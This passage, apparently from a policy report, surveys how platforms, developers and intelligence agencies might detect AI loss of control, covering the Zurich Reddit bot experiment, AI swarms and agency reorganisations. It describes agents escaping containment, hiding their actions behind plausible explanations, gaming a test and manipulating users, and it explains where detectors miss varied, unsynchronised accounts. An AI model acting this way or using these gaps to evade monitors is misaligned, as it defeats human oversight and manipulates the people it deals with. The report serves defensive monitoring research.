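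Because the OECD's monitor counts stories, its entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* records the Observatory's 300-odd cases from July as one incident. Anyone using the monitor to track loss of control would see a single event that month, labelled as harm to the public interest and psychological harm. The entry's summary is AI-written, and the OECD doesn't treat it as its official view. The OECD also notes that incidents have been shrinking as a share of AI news. The Observatory found them growing as a share of posts on X, but both measures depend on what people choose to write about.

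Still, news has an advantage in detecting threats by persuasion, because journalists hear from relatives, police and lawyers, who may discover manipulation that the victim never recognised. The story would usually come after the harm, so it would be more useful for learning what to look for next time than as a warning.

### Twelve traces

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers tightened their containment quickly after the summer's breakouts, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. Bollinger and colleagues looked for ways that outsiders could improve detection. Their 12 traces are listed below, with ratings for how feasible each is to collect and how valuable it would be.

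| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, published by users, in which an AI disobeys, manipulates or pursues a goal of its own | High | High |
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide how much a system is really doing | Medium | High |
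| Unexpected outside connections, or copying between machines | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Information on the security of AI vendors and their suppliers | Medium | Medium |
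| Statistical fingerprints of agents' infrastructure, such as favoured web domains | Medium | Medium |
| Odd patterns of decision-making, such as acting independently | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at an inhuman pace, such as days of unbroken coding | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

These ratings are untested judgements. Bollinger and colleagues name the Observatory's method first among their three priorities, and it may well belong there, because it is cheap and already works. But their endorsement is less independent than it looks, because Shaffer Shane, the Observatory paper's first author, advised them throughout and helped to shape their recommendations.

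Two kinds of case guided the choice of traces. In one, an agent escapes and gathers resources by itself, as in the usual picture of the cyber-led route. In the other, an institution deliberately installs an agent, which then does more than anyone intended. Bollinger and colleagues think the second deserves attention sooner because AI already has the abilities it requires.

Loss of control may not require a deceptive model. Several strands of their research suggested that as an agent proves useful, people check its work less, lose track of what it did, and hand over decisions they never intended to give up. An observer would have to watch the people to detect this, and Bollinger and colleagues know of no technical framework for doing so. Of the 12 traces, institutional records come closest to capturing this change, but a budget might show it a year late. None of the traces deals specifically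 with weapons.

### A proposed international monitor

Bollinger and colleagues want a permanent international body to collect such traces. It would be a network of organisations in different countries, with no single government in charge. Its staff would include open-source investigators and people who understand AI and the places where it is used. AI safety institutes would connect it to records that companies and governments keep private. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that charitable money could pay for a start now, and they call steady funding from outside the industry the most effective single step.

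A monitor of AI threats should be independent of developers because, although they have the best data, they also have products to sell and they decide what outsiders may see, as OpenAI did in the review of the Hugging Face breach. One that starts from public evidence can at least choose its own questions. It can also compare models from every company, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say nobody does for scheming in real use.

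Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that independence limits what the monitor could detect. Open sources alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold many of the most informative records, such as the logs of requests to a model. So the monitor would depend on the institutes for its best evidence, and the institutes depend on developers' goodwill. CAISSI's troubles in 2026 show that a government can weaken this access as easily as a company can. Bollinger and colleagues therefore also call for formal data-sharing agreements with cloud and other infrastructure companies, which would give the monitor a second way to obtain evidence.

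Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning indicators that would give analysts an agreed list of signs, and the federated monitor would supply people to look for them. Neither proposal would by itself oblige anyone to respond. Shaffer Shane and colleagues imagine government responses ranging from a meeting with the developer to the use of emergency powers, and the Observatory has asked companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves. For now, if the Observatory's researchers saw something alarming on X, they could tell AISI and the developer, who would both be free to decide what to do.

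## Platform trust-and-safety teams and the Reddit persuasion experiment

The Loss of Control Observatory learns that an AI has deceived somebody only if a person notices and posts about it. Online platforms don't have to wait for such a post, because they hold the accounts, the posts and the records of who logged in from where. The larger platforms also employ trust-and-safety teams to find and remove abuse. If a misaligned AI tried to persuade people in public under false names, these teams would probably have the best chance of noticing.

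### How platforms find influence campaigns

The teams' most relevant work is on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which groups of accounts work together while hiding who runs them. According to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta removes such groups for their deception and coordination, regardless of what they post. It therefore doesn't have to judge whether a political claim is true, and well-written posts don't protect a network from removal.

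Investigators look for things that unconnected people are unlikely to share, such as devices, internet addresses or web domains. Ads from one Russian campaign, for example, sent readers to fake news sites through a chain of redirects that Meta knew from earlier operations. They also look at timing. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria posted identical messages from different accounts within moments of each other, and Russian operators targeting Hungary's election renamed several dormant Pages at the same time, just before they began campaigning.

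False identities can also give a network away. Iranian operators who posed as American students and designers connected only through proxy or hosting services, which few real students would do. More careful operators keep their accounts apart, as another Iranian network did by using separate staff and devices for each of its brands. Operators can also buy old accounts, which look less suspicious than new ones. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that somebody had probably mass-produced to sell later.

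Copied text used to be an easy way to spot fake accounts, but AI is removing that clue. Every influence network in Meta's August report used generative AI in some way. The most automated was run from Israel, apparently for several clients, and used AI to write comments suited to each post. Its fake accounts boosted a set of main accounts, and Meta removed 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts in all. Although the comments varied, there was still a pattern, because large numbers of accounts kept praising the same few.

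Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works against campaigns that use AI. The evidence comes from campaigns that Meta caught, so it can't show how many others left too few traces to find.

### What the companies still publish

Meta published a threat report every quarter until early 2025. It then covered the second and third quarters in one report, published in December 2025, and has since moved to two reports a year. The August 2026 report includes a terrorist network that Meta had disabled eleven months earlier. Meta still releases technical indicators, such as the web domains a campaign used, so that others can search for them.

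In 2025 Google published a quarterly bulletin listing the influence campaigns it had removed from YouTube and its other services, and TikTok published similar lists with the number of accounts and followers in each network. These lists help with counting campaigns, but they usually include little about how the company found them. X was the most open of the large platforms when it was still Twitter. It released archives of posts from state-backed campaigns, which let outsiders check its conclusions. It stopped doing this after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and in 2023 it also left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, under which Meta still reports.

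Company reports matter more now that the American government has cut back its work on foreign influence. In *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), the Brennan Center urges social media and AI companies to report regularly on the scale of influence campaigns and what the companies did to stop them.

### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. They did not tell Reddit in advance. Users of the forum post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

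*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unpublished draft, describes the system. Software selected new posts that the models could answer without knowing recent news. For about a third of the posts, a model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The system then generated 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, so the accounts were not fully automatic.

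Published figures for the experiment differ, mainly because they count different things.

| What was counted | Number | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts the researchers tried to launch | 34 | The researchers |
| Accounts that Reddit hid within two weeks | 21 | The researchers |
| Accounts that survived | 13 | The researchers and the moderators |
| Comments in total | About 1,700 | The moderators |
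| Comments in the archive released later | 1,532, from 33 accounts | A 2026 analysis |
| Posts the accounts replied to | 1,061 | The draft |
| Posts used to measure persuasion | 478 | The draft |

The first four figures appear in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), a Washington Post report. The archive figures come from *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026). Their archive covers 1,515 discussions, compared with 1,061 posts in the draft. The archive may be larger because it includes comments from five Reddit forums and because the researchers wrote the draft before the experiment ended.

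Reddit's systems "shadow-banned" 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, so the accounts could keep posting but nobody else could see the posts. Yet Reddit didn't know about the experiment until it was over, its chief legal officer said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It had apparently treated the 21 as individual bad accounts and not traced them to an operation with 13 more. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* notes that nobody has explained why the systems missed those 13.

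The forum's volunteer moderators did not detect the experiment. The draft reports that no user suggested an AI had written the comments, although the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators found out because the researchers wrote to them on 17 March 2025, as the study plan required, which an operator with something to hide would not have done. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and waited for its answer before telling users on 26 April, as they explain in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Reddit then banned the remaining accounts.

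A search for synchronised posting would have found little. The accounts posted 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions, so they almost never appeared in the same one, and each comment was new and came after a random delay. Login addresses or devices might still have linked the accounts, but only Reddit could check those.

The operation was also tiny. The researchers said the surviving accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day, presumably in total, in a forum that averages 7,000 posts a day. A campaign to sway an election would have to be far larger and would probably be easier to spot. But an AI system trying to win over one official or one software maintainer would need only a few accounts. The agent in AISI's July incident used several fake identities to pressure one person.

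### What the deltas can't prove

The draft's results on persuasion drew a lot of attention. Posters awarded deltas to 18% of the AI replies that used guessed personal details about them, 17% of those that used only the post, and 9% of those from a model trained to imitate the forum's style, compared with 3% of ordinary human replies. Guessing personal details made no clear difference, since the gap between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error.

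Nobody outside the team has been able to check these figures properly. The researchers decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The study therefore never went through peer review. The released archive doesn't record which model or method produced each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not separate the comments by either.

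A reviewer would have had several objections to raise. The team discarded more than half of the posts because they were later deleted. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the success rate would look too high. The study also compared the best of 16 AI drafts with everything that human users wrote. A delta is a polite public concession in a forum where people have asked to be challenged, and nobody checked whether the people who awarded one still held the new opinion a week later or acted on it.

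The ethical faults also weaken the evidence. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI claimed a personal or professional identity in 43% of the archived comments and appealed to direct experience in 65%. It had no such experience, so the results reflect both its skill in argument and the effect of invented testimony. A model required to be honest might have been much less persuasive.

The university's ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators say the team later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. In one prompt, the team falsely told the model that users had given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler,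 an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the findings important and the risks minimal.

The researchers defended the experiment by saying that people behave differently when they know somebody is trying to persuade them. This is a fair point about method, and because nobody was warned, the experiment is still a useful test of detection. But the defence doesn't fix the problems with the experiment's measurements of persuasion. Controlled experiments with willing participants, several of which Jaidka and Ahmed review, better support the view that AI can argue as persuasively as people.

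### Prompts and posts

AI developers also look for influence campaigns, by searching for customers who use their models to produce the material. OpenAI has published reports on such misuse since 2024. Google has reported on misuse of its Gemini models, and Anthropic described in 2025 how a commercial operator had used Claude to decide when more than 100 fake accounts should comment, like or share.

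An AI developer can read the instructions behind a post, including what the customer wanted to hide, while a platform can see the account that published it, how it logged in and how other users responded. Neither normally has both sets of records. A campaign may also use several models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found with a Chinese operator, so the developers' records can themselves be split between competitors.

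The "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank, published an index of countries' sovereignty that favored Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the ChatGPT accounts that promoted it, and Meta's August report complements this by covering the same campaign on Facebook and Instagram.

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from its own records | Requests in Russian for posts, mostly in English, with orders to remove signs of a Russian author | Fake analysts and journalists, and ads paid for in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzals |
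| Reach | Few views for typical posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each of the related Telegram channels | About 200 followers for its Pages and 200 for its Instagram accounts |
| Action | Banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and shared information with Meta | Removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts |

Meta found its part of the network after reviewing what OpenAI had sent. The operators had spent about $6,400 on Meta ads for a few hundred followers. OpenAI put the whole campaign at the lower end of the third category on an impact scale developed at the Brookings Institution, meaning it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

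Even together, the companies didn't know everything about the operation. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website. Most seem to have been stolen, since 34 of the 36 OpenAI sampled appeared elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI also couldn't establish how the operators in Russia were connected to some real people in Israel who may have represented the institute. If the operators had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer would have had prompts to find, and Meta might never have received a tip.

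### Looking for the person behind the account

Misuse teams want to know who is behind a campaign, and their reports usually end by naming a country, a company or a group of people. Meta says the AI security section of its August report leaves out "AI-driven incidents or unintended behavior", although it briefly mentions a test in which one of its unreleased models interacted with a real website. Meta also says it hasn't yet seen attackers use AI agents extensively.

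A platform could still detect fake accounts that an AI agent ran on its own initiative, because they would be as fake as accounts run by a person. But as with cloud accounts and DNA orders, investigators would probably look for a human culprit, and they might blame the agent's owner, who may not have known about the accounts.

Developers could miss such a case for a different reason. In the Burke campaign, the customer's own requests revealed the deception. An agent acting on its own initiative might start from an innocent request, such as getting a piece of code accepted, and the deception would appear only in what it wrote or did later. A search for suspicious requests would miss this, so the developer would have to check whether the agent's actions went beyond what the customer had asked for.

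A campaign's topic also wouldn't show whether a misaligned AI was behind it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. A misaligned AI that wanted weaker oversight would have reason to join the same debates, and a platform might not be able to tell its posts from those of a state-linked campaign. If a chatbot persuaded people in private conversations, there would be no posts to examine.

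### Swarms of AI agents

Thirteen accounts that ignore each other are hard to find but can do little to create the impression of a popular movement. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that groups of AI agents could create that impression and still be hard to find. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied words, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

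Schroeder and colleagues argue that older botnets were easy to catch because they repeated fixed messages on a schedule. Agents in a swarm could each have their own slang, interests and posting hours, and could build a following before they pushed any message. When they did, readers would see what looked like many independent people reaching the same view. The researchers expect this to be persuasive because people take their cues from what others seem to think, often more than from evidence.

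Schroeder and colleagues' paper is a policy article and doesn't test a swarm on a real platform. They present the harms to democracy as conditional and acknowledge that earlier campaigns often achieved little. During Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The Zurich experiment supports the claim that varied AI accounts can go unnoticed, but those accounts didn't coordinate, so it didn't test faked consensus. The Israeli case, which Meta caught, is the closest to a real example of a swarm.

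To fake agreement, a swarm's agents must also support the same claims at roughly the same time. This leaves a statistical trace, but it is fainter than the one left by copied posts and could be hard to distinguish from a real burst of public feeling. Schroeder and colleagues accept that attackers would learn to imitate genuine movements. They want platforms to run detectors continuously and submit to public audits. They aim to make manipulation harder, since no detector will stop all of it.

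The paper describes swarms controlled by people, usually political actors. It also mentions that agents in a large group might develop shared norms and abandon the limits their designers set. OpenAI's test agents did something like this with their message board, though they were trying to beat a test, not persuade the public.

Schroeder and colleagues also propose an AI Influence Observatory. Universities, nonprofits and international institutions would agree on common standards of evidence, pool limited data in ways that protect users' privacy, and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could use the reports in their own cases. Journalists and whistleblowers would contribute too, because technical signals alone can be ambiguous. The existing Loss of Control Observatory doesn't search for networks of fake accounts.

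The AI Influence Observatory doesn't appear to exist yet. In June 2026, EU DisinfoLab's *From botnets to AI swarms* still listed it among the responses Schroeder's papers propose. In an interview around the same time, Schroeder supported the idea but mentioned no staff, funding or launch date, according to SINTEF's *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms* (2026).

### Outside researchers and the Digital Services Act

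An observatory would need data, and researchers have lost access to much of what they once had. X ended free access to its data feed in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how public posts spread, in 2024. Schroeder told SINTEF that all the major platforms had closed these channels and that researchers could no longer see what was going on.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give qualifying researchers access to public data, such as posts, for work on risks to society. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data. To be approved, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.

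Internal data could help researchers test whether a platform's detectors miss coordinated AI accounts. But a platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security, and it could well make that argument about the signals it uses to catch fake accounts. The procedure is also better suited to a study that takes months than to an investigation of a campaign happening now.

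Enforcement has been slow. The Act's rules for the largest platforms took effect in 2023. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

None of this would have helped with the Zurich experiment, because Reddit wasn't on the Commission's list of very large platforms at the time. Jaidka and Ahmed could analyse the comments because Reddit allowed the moderators to release them after the experiment became a scandal.

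## Intelligence agencies and the closing of US foreign-influence units

Platforms can see the accounts behind an influence campaign, and AI developers may see the prompts, but neither usually learns who ordered it. Intelligence agencies can sometimes find out, because they intercept messages, recruit informants and break into their targets' computers.

Before the 2024 American election, according to CNN, at least two Russian companies were publishing made-up news stories that attacked American politicians who supported Ukraine. An FBI affidavit described "strategy meetings" between one of the companies and Kremlin officials on how to influence voters covertly. Weeks before the vote, military hackers at US Cyber Command targeted the companies' servers and key staff, whereas a platform could only have removed the posts and accounts. The companies kept producing content until Election Day, though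 one of CNN's sources said Cyber Command's operation had slowed them down.

### Looking for a foreign power

American intelligence agencies exist mainly to study foreigners, and the law limits what they may do at home. To wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally must persuade a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or an agent of one. Congress also required a link to a foreign government when it defined foreign malign influence in a defence law of December 2019. The term covers hostile efforts that a foreign government carries out, directs or substantially supports to sway American policy or public opinion. The law named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea and let the director of national intelligence add other countries.

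Without such a rule, secret agencies could decide which of their own citizens' opinions were suspicious. A former official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America's next information war* said analysts already struggle to balance the harm of suspected propaganda against people's freedom to see it and judge for themselves.

If an AI agent on rented machines in Virginia set out to win over Americans with no government involved, its campaign would fall outside the 2019 definition, however large it grew. The FBI could still investigate if the agent committed fraud or broke into a computer, but persuading people is not in itself a crime. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, would be more likely to come across the agent if it rented servers abroad. Analysts would then look for a government behind the campaign and might wrongly attribute it to one.

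Intelligence agencies' usual sources would also be less useful. Nobody would have ordered the campaign, so there would be no meeting to overhear or for an informant to report on. The best evidence would be the agent's written reasoning, which its developer or inference provider would hold. The agencies would have a clear advantage, though, if a foreign developer lost control of an agent and kept quiet about it, because they might be the only outsiders to find out.

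In 2004 Congress relaxed the foreign-power rule with a "lone wolf" provision, which allowed wiretaps on foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to any foreign power or group. Officials said they had never used it, and it lapsed in 2020. A similar exception for AI agents would be harder to justify, because wiretapping an agent that talks to the public would also pick up what members of the public say to it.

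Another approach is to start with the people being impersonated. Deric Palmer, a former Army investigator, told Nextgov/FCW that in one year his team of three, with help from contractors, had dealt with 242,000 social media accounts impersonating senior defence officials. The team looked for anyone pretending to be those officials, so it didn't first have to establish that a foreign state was responsible.

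### The Foreign Malign Influence Center

The 2019 law also created the Foreign Malign Influence Center for this work, within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence organisations. The centre opened in 2022 and absorbed the post of election threats executive, which dated from 2019. Just before the 2024 election, it issued public statements about Russian AI-generated videos that purported to show voter fraud.

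In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that other parts of ODNI would absorb the centre's core functions. By then the Trump administration had closed or cut the main related units.

| Unit | What it did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | About 30 people tracked foreign meddling and told platforms what foreign spies were doing on their sites | The attorney general dissolved it in February 2025 |
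| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Exposed and countered foreign propaganda | Congress let its funding expire, and the administration formally closed it in April 2025 |
| Election teams at CISA, part of Homeland Security | Passed intelligence to local election offices and helped them resist hackers | CISA paused their work in 2025 and reassigned staff or put them on leave |
| ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated the agencies' work on foreign influence | ODNI announced in August 2025 that it would move the core functions elsewhere |

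The government gave two main reasons in ODNI's *Fact Sheet*. The first was that parts of the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center already monitored foreign attempts to influence the public. The second was free speech. ODNI said the previous administration had used the centre and its predecessors "to justify the suppression of free speech and to censor political opposition". It also claimed to have found a years-long relationship with social media companies that was not based on objective metrics.

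Its main example dates from October 2020. ODNI said a predecessor of the centre had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on how to respond to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, shortly before Twitter removed the story. Donald Trump was president then, so the example can't show what the Biden administration did with the centre. It could still worry anyone who thinks spy agencies should stay away from news stories.

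ODNI expected the change to save at least $7 million a year, about 1% of the savings it planned from the whole reorganisation, so money clearly wasn't the reason. Its claim that the work was duplicated is harder to judge from outside. ODNI named the counterintelligence centre as one of the places where the work already happened, but the same document lists the centre's future priorities as security clearances, counterintelligence threats and leaks, and doesn't mention foreign influence.

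Critics reply that the work needs a dedicated office. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which studies foreign interference, called the centre the last federal body devoted to tracking state-sponsored interference. The Brennan Center says that the centre's duties are now fragmented among other offices. Tim Haugh, who led the NSA and Cyber Command until Trump fired him in April 2025, told CNN that the government now had fewer ways to expose or punish foreign campaigns. But Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, was confident that the agencies would still assess such campaigns and warn policymakers.

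Both sides could be partly right. Analysts can continue their work in another office, but Crawford was talking about warnings to policymakers, and the centre had also warned the public. CNN could not establish which agency would now warn the public.

### Who has the job now

In May 2026 it emerged that two officials, Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi, would share the post of election threats executive, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). Mastro is from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments that draw on all the agencies. Cangialosi is deputy director of the counterintelligence centre, which works against foreign spying. For months before this emerged, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had the job. The NSA has also chosen an election lead, according to a CNN story carried by KION.

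All these posts concern elections. ODNI did not answer when CNN asked whether it still had a senior specialist on foreign influence in general. Mastro and Cangialosi would presumably not be responsible for an AI that pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code or talked an official into relaxing a safety rule, since neither is an attack on an election.

### What the public heard before the midterms

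In March 2026 Gabbard told a Senate committee that the agencies had identified no foreign threat to November's congressional elections, as Zengerle, Chiacu and Landay (2026) reported in *Top US spy says no foreign threats to November elections*. The agencies' annual threat assessment omitted foreign election interference for the first time since 2017. In July President Trump gave a televised address on the subject, but his specific allegation was about China and the 2020 election, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026).

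The classified assessment later changed. On 21 October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, told reporters about a new assessment, which found that Russia was trying to harm the Democratic Party and that China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts (Matishak, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, 2026). The agencies saw no attempt to hack voting systems. The two men also said their access to intelligence had improved under Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor (DiMolfetta, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*, 2026).

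The government did issue some warnings. On a call with state officials in August, CISA acknowledged that foreign actors were trying to influence the elections but gave no specifics, as PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* reported. On 16 October, the FBI and CISA published an alert about AI-powered cyberattacks, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). Two days before the vote, CNN described the channels for warning election officials about such threats as the weakest since 2016, in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Minnesota found replacements for almost everything else the federal government had provided, but its top election official, Steve Simon, said intelligence briefings were "not something that we can just go to a store and buy", according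 to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*.

University researchers and private companies publicly identified the most detailed case. On 20 October a month-old account on X posted two fake videos making accusations against a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen automated accounts shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings spread one of the videos. One video had about 857,000 views within a day, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). By late on 21 October X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones.

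Several research groups blamed Storm-1516, a Russian operation they had followed for years. They knew its habits, such as hiring actors and using AI to swap their faces, and some of the accounts had spread its earlier stories. A misaligned AI running its first campaign would have no such history, so researchers would have less to recognise. The number of views is also weak evidence of persuasion. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers who identified the operation, thinks such videos mostly reinforce what people already believe.

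The government's relative silence doesn't show that its analysts missed anything. In 2025 they finished an assessment of foreign influence on the 2024 election, but the public learned of its findings only in September 2026, when *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) quoted unnamed sources. The government had published versions of its assessments of the 2020 and 2022 elections.

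### France and the European Union

France still investigates foreign influence campaigns and publishes what it finds. VIGINUM, an agency of roughly 60 people under the prime minister's security secretariat, has done this since 2021 using publicly accessible data. Under its rules, a campaign counts as foreign digital interference only if it threatens the nation's fundamental interests, uses plainly false or misleading content, spreads that content deliberately and on a large scale by artificial or automated means, and involves a foreign state or foreign non-state body, at least indirectly. In May 2025, VIGINUM published a study of 77 operations that it attributed to Storm-1516, more than a year before the group's videos about the Senate candidate.

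The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, has a few dozen people working on what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference. They look for manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour by state or non-state actors and their proxies. In March 2025 the service reported 505 incidents over a year, involving about 38,000 channels. It classified channels by who was behind them, from official government outlets to channels that merely align with a state, so the scale has no category for an AI acting on no one's behalf.

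The definitions would treat three possible sources of a campaign roughly as follows, though nobody appears to have tested the definitions on an AI acting alone.

| Source of the campaign | US law of 2019 | VIGINUM | EU diplomatic service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government using AI | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A foreign company's AI, acting on its own | Not covered | Arguable | Arguable |
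| A domestic company's AI, acting on its own | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

An American model that manipulates people could therefore count as domestic in Ohio and foreign in Lyon. France might find it easier to investigate than the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. VIGINUM would still have to argue that a company was involved in a campaign it never intended. A campaign of a few fake accounts pressing one person would probably also be too small to meet VIGINUM's condition on scale.

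### The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center

The NSA's centre for AI security has a more technical job. It began in 2023 as the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which was meant to draw on foreign intelligence and develop advice on good practice, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. Now renamed, it promotes the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors.

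The NSA's public web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the centre's field as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". It lists digital attacks, theft and damage, and the adversaries it describes are people trying to gain an advantage over the United States. "Doing the wrong thing" could also describe a misaligned agent, but the page treats the AI system mainly as something to defend.

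The centre's part in October's guidance on control incidents widened this a little, because such incidents need not involve an adversary. In its press release, the NSA (2026) gave the examples of agents bypassing network restrictions, moving sensitive data and breaking into systems, which all belong to the cyber-led route. It is not publicly known whether the NSA searches foreign networks for stray agents.

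The AI security centre's place in the NSA is also uncertain. In September the agency began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for AI, which should be fully working by January 2027. It was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI security centre, according to Matishak's *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (2026).

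### Intelligence on biological threats

Gabbard's reorganisation also cut back ODNI's National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, for an expected saving of about $29 million a year, and its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, for about $10 million. ODNI argued that the National Intelligence Council already followed both subjects and that acting on global health was not ODNI's job. Spy agencies still collect intelligence on weapons programmes, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has long had a medical intelligence centre that follows foreign disease outbreaks and biological threats.

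These offices mostly study foreign governments, terrorist groups and outbreaks abroad. If an AI system recruited an American to order DNA from an American supplier, the first official trace would be a report to the FBI under the November screening policy. The FBI is both a police force and a member of the intelligence community, so it could compare that report with intelligence from abroad. It is unclear from published accounts of the policy whether the FBI will do this. The agencies rank the subjects they collect intelligence on in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes AI systems acting on their own.

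## Whether anyone watches for an AI system winning people over

Platforms and intelligence agencies mostly look for people who use AI to persuade other people. An AI system trying to win people over would do the persuading itself, possibly in private conversations. A chatbot might keep a lonely user company for weeks, mention that its developer was treating it badly, and then ask the user to run a program or write to a politician. This would look like friendship to the user, and normally only the developer, or another company running the model, could read the conversation and check whether the model was asking other users for the same favour.

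An early sign of this threat would be a model that kept steering users towards something they hadn't asked about and that benefited the model, especially if it steered many unconnected users the same way. Influence alone is not such a sign, because models routinely change people's minds, and should when someone is about to mix bleach with ammonia. Developers have published a good deal about how their models affect people, but very little about signs like this kind of steering.

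### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), in which OpenAI estimated from real traffic that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no sample size. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.15% was 1.2 million people a week. With advice from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI had first written a guide to distinguish healthy use from worrying attachment, such as when someone seems devoted to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships or obligations.

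OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly. Such conversations are so rare that a detector that finds a useful share of them will also flag many people who are fine. Clinicians who judged the model's replies in this and other sensitive areas agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

The company also said that an update had cut unwanted replies in these conversations by about 80%, and that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests before each release. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so they measure how a new model treats someone who already seems attached. They wouldn't show whether a released model had begun to encourage attachment for a purpose. Neither would an earlier randomised trial on loneliness and dependence, run with the MIT Media Lab, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks.

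### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

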